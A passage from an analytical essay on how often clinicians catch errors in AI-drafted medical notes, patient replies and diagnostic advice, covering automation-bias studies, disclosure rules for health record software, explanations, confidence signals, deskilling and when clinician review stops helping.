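Trends over time are ambiguous for the same reason. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes to notice early when physicians become less vigilant. A sudden rise in unedited notes is worth investigating, but careful doctors would also edit less if the vendor had improved the scribe or adapted it to each doctor's preferred wording. If Team B's vendor adapted the scribe to the team's style, the team would make far fewer edits but miss as many errors as before.

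To tell these cases apart, someone has to compare a sample of final notes with what happened in the visit, or put known errors into drafts and see whether clinicians find them.

A hospital can use its edit rate to calculate the minimum share of signed notes that are wrong without checking the notes, provided it has a trustworthy estimate of how many drafts are wrong. Errors remain in any draft that a clinician leaves unchanged, so if 30 per cent of drafts contain errors and clinicians edit only 20 per cent, at least 10 per cent of the signed notes are wrong, even if every edit fixed an error. At UC Davis, physicians edited 85 per cent of the measured notes, which is more than enough to have corrected every bad draft, so the calculation can't show whether any signed notes were wrong.

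In the example, the calculation reveals missed errors only for Team A, which missed far fewer than Team B. Team A had errors in 10 per cent of its drafts and edited 9 per cent, so at least 1 per cent of its notes, or 10, must still be wrong, which is the number it missed. Team B edited 50 per cent of its drafts, enough to have fixed every error, but 80 errors remain.

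## How often do reviewers catch AI errors?

The detection rate measures how often clinicians correct AI errors. It is the number of errors they correct divided by the total number of errors, including those they miss. A doctor who finds the ibuprofen advice odd but sends it anyway has not detected the error under this definition.

It is hard to measure how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary use because nobody knows how many outputs were wrong to begin with. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a scribe in outpatient care, 47 per cent of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, meaning text the software had made up, including drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking habits. These staff were evidently reading at least some of their drafts, but they could report only the errors they noticed.

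Testers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the AI's outputs. If a tester plants 20 errors and reviewers correct 10, the detection rate is 50 per cent. Review time and edit rates don't measure detection, because a doctor can look at a false sentence for a minute and still believe it, or rewrite the sentence next to it and miss the error.

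A good test also includes correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a perfect detection rate. It needs a fair number of errors too, because a reviewer who finds 10 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

### How many errors get through

If a share *e* of outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, the share of all outputs that reaches patients with an error is

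*e* × (1 − *d*)

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a measured value for *e* of 3.4 per cent. Evaluators found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses from a language model that advised clinicians in African primary care. At that rate, 34 of every 1,000 responses would be wrong. Reviewers would miss about 3 of those if they caught 90 per cent, and 17 if they caught half.

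A lower error rate (*e*) doesn't necessarily make patients safer, because the share of errors that clinicians catch (*d*) can fall with it. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a model rarely makes mistakes. If a vendor halves its error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but doctors go from catching 60 per cent of errors to catching 20 per cent, the share of outputs that reach patients with an error stays at 4 per cent.

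The detection rate can fall, however, even when fewer errors get through. Suppose an AI scribe's drafts contain 20 invented findings, of which doctors catch 16, and 20 wrong doses, of which they catch 5. They catch 21 of the 40 errors, or 53 per cent. If the vendor then eliminates the invented findings, the detection rate drops to 25 per cent, but the number of missed errors falls from 19 to 15. A hospital therefore needs to know both the detection rate and the number of missed errors, preferably for each kind of error.

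### Drafted replies to patients

The experiment closest to the ibuprofen example is by Biro and colleagues, who published it in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

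- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four erroneous drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

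Only five of the 20 doctors corrected the draft for the child with ketoacidosis. Some doctors may have noticed the misspelt drug name and left it because the patient would understand it, but that reason doesn't apply to the child's draft.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35 to 45 per cent) sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. These doctors would look like careful reviewers in an audit of edits.

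Although the doctors had missed most of the errors, 90 per cent said in a survey after the task that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that relied on their opinion to judge whether the drafts were safe would have been falsely reassured.

The study's 80 chances to observe a catch came from 20 doctors reviewing the same four errors. The catch rate therefore reflects those four errors more than AI errors in general. Different errors could easily have produced a rate of 15 or 60 per cent.

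### Flawed advice on a diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had to produce their own answers. Their trial, published in NEJM AI in 2026, included 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and evaluate AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

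The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Ashoo (2026) reports the journal's figures as 76 per cent accuracy with the flawed advice and 90 per cent without it (*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). These match the results for physicians' first-choice diagnoses in the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The preprint's main outcome was a broader reasoning score, which also covered the evidence physicians cited and the next steps they proposed. The flawed advice lowered that score by 14 percentage points after adjustment (confidence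 interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice must have been right about 62 per cent of the time on the other three. This is only roughly a detection rate, because it includes physicians who never looked at the advice. For the same reason, the errors probably lowered accuracy more among those who read them than the averages suggest.

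Still, 62 per cent is much better than the one-third in the message study, probably because the tasks differed. A physician who has to list possible diagnoses and argue for and against them must think about the case even if she has read the AI's answer, whereas a doctor with a finished reply can simply send it. The comparison is loose, because the cases, errors and doctors also differed.

In the trial, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice often enough to lower their accuracy. Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show this because every participant had the training.

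### Hallucinations when the stakes are high

The lowest detection rate comes from a September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine, in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8 per cent of the hallucinations and that 13 per cent of the clinicians found none. At that detection rate, reviewers would miss about 29 of the 34 wrong responses in the earlier example.

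The clinicians were no better at catching dangerous errors than trivial ones, so the errors they missed were presumably about as serious as those in the notes before review. This weakens the argument that a busy doctor can safely skim a note if she looks hard at the risky parts, because clinicians who did that well would catch a larger share of the dangerous errors.

The simulation may have hidden some of the effect, because clinicians who know there is no real patient have less reason to check a dangerous drug more carefully than a harmless one. But the result at least puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that doctors who skim their drafts catch the errors that matter.

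### Electrocardiograms and mammograms

Doctors were accepting wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, long before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting.

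This implies that clinicians rejected three-quarters of the false diagnoses, so they did far better than the doctors in the message study. But some patients were still harmed, because they took blood thinners for a condition they didn't have.

The mammogram evidence is more worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. In fact, the researchers chose the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

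| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these radiologists could check the suggestion against the scan in front of them, without opening a chart or remembering a conversation. But even the most experienced got more than half of the cases wrong where the suggestion was wrong.

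Later work has found similar effects, along with benefits from correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below what participants achieved without help. A clinic that abandoned its software because doctors sometimes follow bad advice would also lose the good advice. Whether that would be sensible depends largely on *e*.

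### The case that human review works

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review makes a meaningful difference, and cite a fall in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Most of that improvement happened before any physician reviewed the notes, so the fall doesn't show that physicians caught almost 90 per cent of the errors.

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, playing it repeatedly and at different speeds, and compared all three versions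 with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

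The transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 errors, or 91 per cent. The physicians removed 20 of the remaining 41, or 49 per cent. Removing errors is the transcriptionists' job, and they work from the recording. A hospital that adopts an ambient scribe usually has no transcriptionists, so the 49 per cent is the relevant figure for its doctors.

If the physicians had received the software's text directly and removed the same 49 per cent of its errors, about 240 would have remained, more than one per note. They might have caught a larger share, since the transcriptionists had presumably already removed the most obvious mistakes from the text they actually reviewed, or a smaller one, since they would have had more than ten times as many errors to find.

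Even so, removing about half of the clinically significant errors from real patients' notes is a respectable result. The physicians removed only about 27 per cent of the other errors, so they seem to have concentrated on the ones that mattered. This conflicts with the finding that junior clinicians did no better when the stakes were higher. However, the difference between the two removal rates is only suggestive, because there were just 41 significant errors.

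But some physicians had clearly not read the whole note. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained such a blank, and in three the missing word was clinically significant.

### What makes an error hard to see

In Zhou and colleagues, physicians corrected 19 of 31 substitutions that made no sense in context (61 per cent) and 41 of 174 deletions, where words had gone missing (24 per cent). One note recorded oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, "every four hours for pain" when the physician had dictated "every four hours as needed". The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the physician signed the note.

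Omissions are hard to see because nothing on the page is wrong. The doctor has to work out for herself what the text should contain and compare the draft with that. For example, a reply that recommends fluids and rest for a vomiting child is reasonable advice for a stomach bug but dangerous if the child has diabetes, and the doctor will notice the problem only if she has already thought of diabetes. O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions account for most errors in AI-drafted notes.

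The opposite error, where the software adds something false, is hard to notice when the wording is plausible. In one response in the African evaluation, the model read "FGC" in a clinical note as female genital circumcision, when the writer meant "fair general condition". A clinician would probably notice that mistake, but would be less likely to question another response, which said a patient had no signs of dehydration when the original note had not mentioned hydration. Most patients have no signs of dehydration, so the statement looks right.

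Language models seldom produce the nonsense that older speech recognition did. Physicians were good at catching such errors, which also gave them a reason to read the rest of the note carefully. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that a fluent note with a serious error may receive less scrutiny than a rough draft. A pilot at NYU Langone, covering 100 hospital admissions, is consistent with this suggestion. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, residents edited the AI's summaries of hospital stays less than summaries written by physicians, but the senior physicians who reviewed them afterwards found more inaccuracies in the AI's.

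Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. The experiments could not test this well because they contained so many errors. Four of the 18 message drafts were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions and half of the diagnostic advice given to the flawed-advice group. Biro and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the 14 correct drafts were enough to make the doctors less vigilant. A doctor whose software makes errors in 3 per cent of drafts would see one in about every 33, and may go days without seeing any.

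Time pressure probably makes all of this worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. The physicians in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per case, five times as long as clinicians at the Dutch hospital typically spent on a patient's message, and the flawed advice still misled them. Time matters most when checking takes effort. In two minutes, a doctor can check a drug name but can't reconstruct a patient's week in hospital. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify.

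Errors are hardest to catch when the clinician reviewing the note was not there. The physicians who reviewed their own dictation had at least seen the patient and chosen the words, though half of them waited 23 hours or more before signing. A doctor who signs a discharge summary of other people's work may see nothing unusual in an invented detail that would surprise the patient's nurse.

### From test cases to the clinic

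Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written vignettes instead of real-time consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Vignettes differ from practice in some ways that raise the rate at which reviewers catch errors and others that lower it.

In practice, a doctor has advantages that should help her catch errors the doctors in the experiments missed. She may have known the patient for years, and would remember that the woman with the sore knee takes apixaban, or that the vomiting child has a diabetic brother. She can open the full record, and she will have to face the patient if she is wrong. But she may also check less carefully, because she has an inbox to clear, the phone rings, and the last hundred drafts were fine. Study participants tend to suspect they are being tested, which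 should make them more careful than usual.

Studies of junior staff probably understate what experienced doctors would catch. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with 20 residents, those with more training had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias, although the sample is small and the residents read descriptions instead of images. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and found that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The 15.8 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for a senior physician, but it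 may be a fair one for a hospital at night, when junior doctors do much of the work.

But seniority can't explain why participants in the message study caught only a third of the errors, because they were all practising primary care doctors doing a familiar task.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, offers some reassurance. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They reasonably take this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content, but the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot usually reached the conclusion doctors would have reached anyway, the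 two sets of notes would look similar even if doctors had copied it.

Evidence from real documents suggests that how often clinicians catch errors depends at least as much on the kind of error as on the setting, so no single percentage describes how well they review. Physicians removed about half of the significant errors left in their own dictated notes. Clinicians in the paediatric discharge trial removed most unsupported additions but missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations.

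A hospital that hasn't measured its own detection rate shouldn't assume that its doctors catch more than about half of the errors in AI-drafted text, and it should assume they catch a smaller share of omissions. If 5.3 per cent of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as the UC Davis physicians judged, and doctors catch half of those errors, about 27 of every 1,000 signed notes will still contain one.

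## Does knowing a system's limits help clinicians judge its output?

Clinicians might catch more errors if they knew which ones to expect. HealthDay (2026) reports that Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, finds that his employer's ambient scribe misses emotional tone. He says that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say. A therapist who knows about this weakness can go straight to the draft's account of the patient's mood and correct it from memory, when they might otherwise have spent that time checking dates.

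### What a reviewer needs to know

A doctor who reviews AI drafts should know what data the software used, which patients its makers tested it on, how and how often it fails, and when not to use it. For the ibuprofen reply, the doctor might have learned that the software reads only the patient's latest message, was tested on young adults who take few medicines, mostly fails by missing drug interactions, and should not be used for questions about medicines. Any one of these facts would have given the doctor a reason to open the medication list.

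General AI literacy, such as knowing that language models can state falsehoods fluently, is much vaguer than knowing how a particular product fails. A doctor who knows only that has equal reason to distrust all forty of her drafted replies, and she can't investigate them all. Knowing how the product fails helps her choose which ones to investigate. To recognize that a reply suggesting ibuprofen is wrong, she still has to see that the patient takes apixaban and remember that the two drugs interact.

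Suppose a tool gets 50 of every 1,000 draft replies wrong, and half of those errors are in the 100 drafts that give advice about medicines. A doctor who knows only the overall rate expects an error in one draft in 20, but doesn't know which drafts are more likely to be wrong. If she also knows about the problem with medicines, she can expect an error in one in four of those drafts and in only one in 36 of the others. If she has forty messages to answer, about four will concern medicines, and she may well have time to check those four drafts against the patients' charts.

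WISeR, a pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance in six US states, gives a real example of a lopsided failure rate. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on medical AI, reports that the AI approved 62 per cent of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these may not have been errors, since the software may pass doubtful requests to a person. Still, a reviewer who knows the figure has good reason to be sceptical when the AI withholds approval. The figures don't show how many requests the AI wrongly approved, so they can't help a reviewer judge its approvals.

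### Disclosure rules for health record software

Since January 2025, US clinicians have been able to look up many of these facts for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, in their health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. A rule from ONC (2024) required developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how well it performed, what risks it carried (Nonalgorithmic) and which uses were inappropriate (Healthcare Dive). People often call such a disclosure a model card.

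ONC is now abolishing the AI disclosure requirement. It proposed this in December 2025 and published the final rule on 28 October 2026, with effect from 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. ONC then removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, but it still dropped the disclosure requirement. The final rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

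ONC's main argument is that clinicians hardly used the model cards. National Law Review notes that this evidence came from developers, and they bear the cost of writing the cards. But Nonalgorithmic, which criticises the decision, agrees that few clinicians read them at the bedside. ONC also argued that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The general counsel of Abridge, a scribe company, told reporters that it broadly supported the proposal as a modernisation that keeps up with the speed of AI.

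The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the cards because hospitals have struggled with AI tools whose workings they can't see. The American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and raise the cost of liability. Leigh Burchell of the health-records company Altera Digital Health told HealthDay that developers in her trade group held many different views, but that the group thought companies should be open about the data their AI relies on.

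Some commenters objected that the cards were really for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. This seems to me the better argument, because a doctor doesn't need to look up a tool's limits for every patient. If one pharmacist reads the card and tells 200 doctors that the tool ignores the medication list, the card has been useful, though the usage figures will count only one reader. But the cards were useful only where someone passed the information on, and the rule did not require hospitals to do that.

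Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises. A large health system can probably get it. A rural hospital has less leverage, since two companies held more than 70 per cent of the hospital record market, according to a 2022 study that HealthDay cites. ONC doesn't expect lower prices to make up for this, since it assumes developers will invest their savings in innovation. The FDA's fourth criterion still gives makers of exempt software a reason to describe how they tested it, but the agency's guidance is not binding.

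### Training

Hospitals can also train clinicians to expect AI errors. There is little evidence on how much this helps, partly because trials have trained all their participants, leaving no untrained group for comparison. In the NEJM AI trial, physicians still showed automation bias after a 20-hour course, but the trial couldn't measure how much worse they would have done without the course.

To test whether training in a system's limits helps physicians judge its output, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each split between sound and flawed advice. They would then compare how far the flawed advice lowered scores with and without training. They should also compare scores when the advice is sound, because a course that teaches doctors to distrust AI could make them reject good advice as well as bad. A test that contained only flawed advice would miss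 this problem and make the course look effective.

A brief warning evidently isn't enough to stop AI output from sometimes making clinicians' answers worse. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They reminded the physicians that its output could contain errors and encouraged them to challenge it. Among the physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps still fell in 8 per cent of cases. The reminder may have prevented other mistakes, but the trial had no unwarned group for comparison.

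These warnings and courses also mostly concern AI in general. A doctor who has spent 20 hours learning about language models may still not know that her clinic's software drafts replies without access to the medication list, though a colleague could tell her this in one sentence.

### Explanations

Many products explain their answers to make review easier, but a clinician may take a persuasive explanation as further evidence for a wrong answer. This apparently happened in the trial by Teng and colleagues, where novice medical students did worse after misleading explanations. The students' confidence was also no guide to whether their answers were right, so they couldn't have used their own doubts to decide which cases to check again.

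Experienced doctors seem better at resisting wrong AI advice. In a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises the results. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

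Even for lay people, the explanations could help on average. If both percentages are changes from the same starting point, the gains outweigh the losses as long as the AI is wrong in fewer than about 38 per cent of cases (13 ÷ 34). Most products would have error rates well below that. But the average treats all errors as equal, and it would look good even if users followed nearly every wrong answer. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know how explanations affect them when the AI is wrong.

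Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and left GPT-4's own mistakes uncorrected.

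| Advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the AI's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. Those who saw the reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0 per cent) than when it was right (90.8 per cent), which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were checking the argument.

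Some of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, though they point out that this excludes the cases where the advice mattered most. The figure of 30.4 per cent is also based on only four wrong diagnoses.

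When radiologists were given a list of five diagnoses, they usually adopted the top one even when it was wrong. This result is more surprising, because having a choice might be expected to make them think, and the FDA used to object to software that offered only one option. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything that isn't on it.

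An explanation may also leave out the fact a reviewer most needs. Software could justify the ibuprofen reply on the grounds that a short course with food is a standard treatment for a sore knee. That is true for most patients, and the doctor could examine the reasoning carefully and find no flaw. A note that the reply was drafted without the medication list would not explain the recommendation, but it would probably have prompted her to check the chart.

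### Confidence signals

Software can also show clinicians how far to trust each answer. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

Physicians in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Beside each recommendation they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the averaged results of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

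Because physicians received the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. That figure could make a physician more careful in general, but it couldn't show which three recommendations were bad.

Confidence signals are promising because, unlike training, they address whether a particular output is wrong. But if none of the three models can see the medication list, they may all rate the ibuprofen reply as accurate, and the green light then gives the doctor another reason to send it. Other models may also recognise errors planted by researchers more easily than mistakes a model makes naturally.

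A good warning signal could make patients safer while doctors review less. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI-written drafts contain errors and doctors catch half of them unaided, so 25 get through. The clinic then adds a traffic light that flags 40 of the 50. Doctors correct every error it flags and stop checking the drafts marked green. Only 10 errors now get through, but patients read the green drafts without any doctor having checked them, so the clinic should stop describing those drafts as reviewed.

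### Judging the case before seeing the AI

A clinician who reaches her own conclusion before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. In the Nature Medicine study, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, particularly when it came with an explanation. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, calls this a form of automation bias, according to Columbia DBMI. Although these physicians generally resisted bad advice, this deference made them more vulnerable to it.

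The trial by Everett and colleagues compared giving physicians an AI's analysis before and after they answered a case themselves. Physicians had an hour to complete up to six written cases. Forty-three of them first answered each case using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, and it produced its own analysis and a synthesis showing where the two agreed and disagreed. They could then revise their answers. The other 27 physicians had the AI's analysis from the start.

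| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, before the AI | 75% | not separately reported |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Physicians who thought first did no better overall, and they scored 8.9 per cent lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. This doesn't contradict the dermatology study. The AI alone scored higher than unaided physicians, and its analysis contained no planted errors, so deferring to it was usually a good policy. The trial measured how much thinking independently lowers scores when the AI is mostly right. Thinking independently should help when the AI is wrong, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

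The 75 per cent score comes from the 43 physicians' own first answers, before they saw the AI, not from a separate group. Some of their improvement to 82 per cent may therefore come from looking at the case again.

The AI was also less independent when it answered after the physician. In a sample of cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time if it had seen them, against 3 per cent if it had not. It sometimes followed the physician even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard her answers. A physician who hears her own opinion repeated may take it for confirmation. To avoid this, the software should analyse the case without her answers and compare the two only afterwards, which is straightforward, at least technically.

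Thinking first took physicians 57 seconds longer per case. This difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Even one extra minute on each of forty messages would add 40 minutes to a doctor's morning, and a hospital that bought the software to save time is unlikely to allow that.

A clinic could instead ask clinicians for a first judgement only where the software often fails or a mistake would do serious harm. When a patient asks about a medicine, the screen could show the medication list and ask the doctor to choose "safe", "unsafe" or "need more information" before it reveals the draft. That might take ten seconds. In the ibuprofen case, the screen would have shown the doctor the apixaban before she read the friendly draft approving ibuprofen.

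### Loss of skill

These remedies all assume that the reviewer could have done the task herself. A traffic light can prompt a doctor to recheck a draft, but she needs to know about blood thinners to see what is wrong with it. If she loses that knowledge because software has done the work for years, her reviews will get worse, however well she understands the software. Everett and colleagues name "clinician deskilling" among the risks of relying on AI, though a one-hour experiment can't measure it.

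Junior doctors may face a bigger problem, because they may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. In the dermatology study, resistance to bad advice increased with clinical experience, which doctors have traditionally gained by examining patients and reaching their own conclusions. A doctor who has approved AI drafts since her first year may, after fifteen years, have had much less practice at making decisions than her seniority suggests. This is an inference, since today's experienced doctors trained without such tools.

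Loss of skill is hard to measure. If clinicians perform worse without AI after a hospital introduces it than they did before, the decline could have causes other than lost skill. Patients, workloads and staff may have changed over the same period. If clinicians use the AI for most patients, those they see without it may also be unusual. Stronger evidence would come from randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the tool for several months and then testing all of them without it.

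A hospital that measures only how clinicians perform with the software on won't notice if their own ability declines, because the software may keep the combined results steady or even improve them. The loss would become visible when the software failed, or when an update introduced errors that doctors could once have spotted. Regular work without AI would reveal the loss earlier and give clinicians practice, but those patients would go without the AI's help. Simulated cases avoid that drawback.

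### Testing whether users know where a tool fails

A hospital can test whether its clinicians understand a tool by asking them to predict its failures. Asking whether they trust the tool doesn't show this, since most doctors in the experiment with drafted replies trusted the AI after missing most of its errors.

The hospital first needs a record of the tool's performance. If the tool drafts replies, pharmacists and doctors could check its drafts for 100 past messages against the patients' charts. Suppose they find errors in 10 drafts. The hospital then shows other doctors the 100 messages without the drafts and asks each doctor to pick the 20 that the tool is most likely to get wrong.

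A doctor who picks at random will include about two of the 10 failures. One who includes seven knows something useful about the software, but one who includes two or three probably doesn't, however much AI training she has had. The hospital should also ask doctors why they made their picks. If most of them pick long, emotional messages but the software fails on short questions about medicines, the hospital can tell them they are expecting failures in the wrong kind of message.

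Language models can give different answers to the same question. Everett and colleagues found that their system sometimes recommended different diagnoses to different physicians for the same case. The hospital should therefore have the software draft each reply several times and ask doctors to predict which messages most often lead to faulty drafts. It should repeat the exercise after an important update, because doctors who learned the old version's faults may be checking for errors that no longer occur.

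If few doctors can predict the software's failures, the hospital could give them more training, print "medication list not checked" above the send button, or stop using the software for questions about medicines. A doctor who predicts the failures well knows when to open the chart, and the hospital can check the audit log to see whether she opens it.

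## When is it justified to remove clinician review?

A hospital whose doctors rarely catch the AI's mistakes can try to improve their review, or it can stop requiring review and tell patients so. Removing review has risks, but so does keeping weak review. A patient who has run out of tablets has to wait for a doctor's approval. She also assumes that the doctor considered her case, so she has less reason to question the result. Doctors will also sometimes replace a correct AI output with a worse one.

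### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Doctors reviewing them catch 30 per cent of the errors, or 6, but also wrongly change 1 per cent of the 980 correct outputs, or about 10. Without review, patients would have received 20 wrong outputs. With review, they receive about 24: the 14 errors the doctors missed and the 10 they added. If all errors are equally harmful, these patients would be better off without the review.

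Review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds:

*e* × *d* = (1 − *e*) × *f*

As before, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The new term, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers make wrong. The table shows how many errors reviewers have to catch if *f* is 1 per cent.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of errors reviewers must catch to break even |
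|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 99% |

As software becomes more accurate, it therefore becomes harder for clinician review to improve the results. If slightly under 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, reviewers who wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct ones introduce more errors than they fix, even if they catch every error the software makes.

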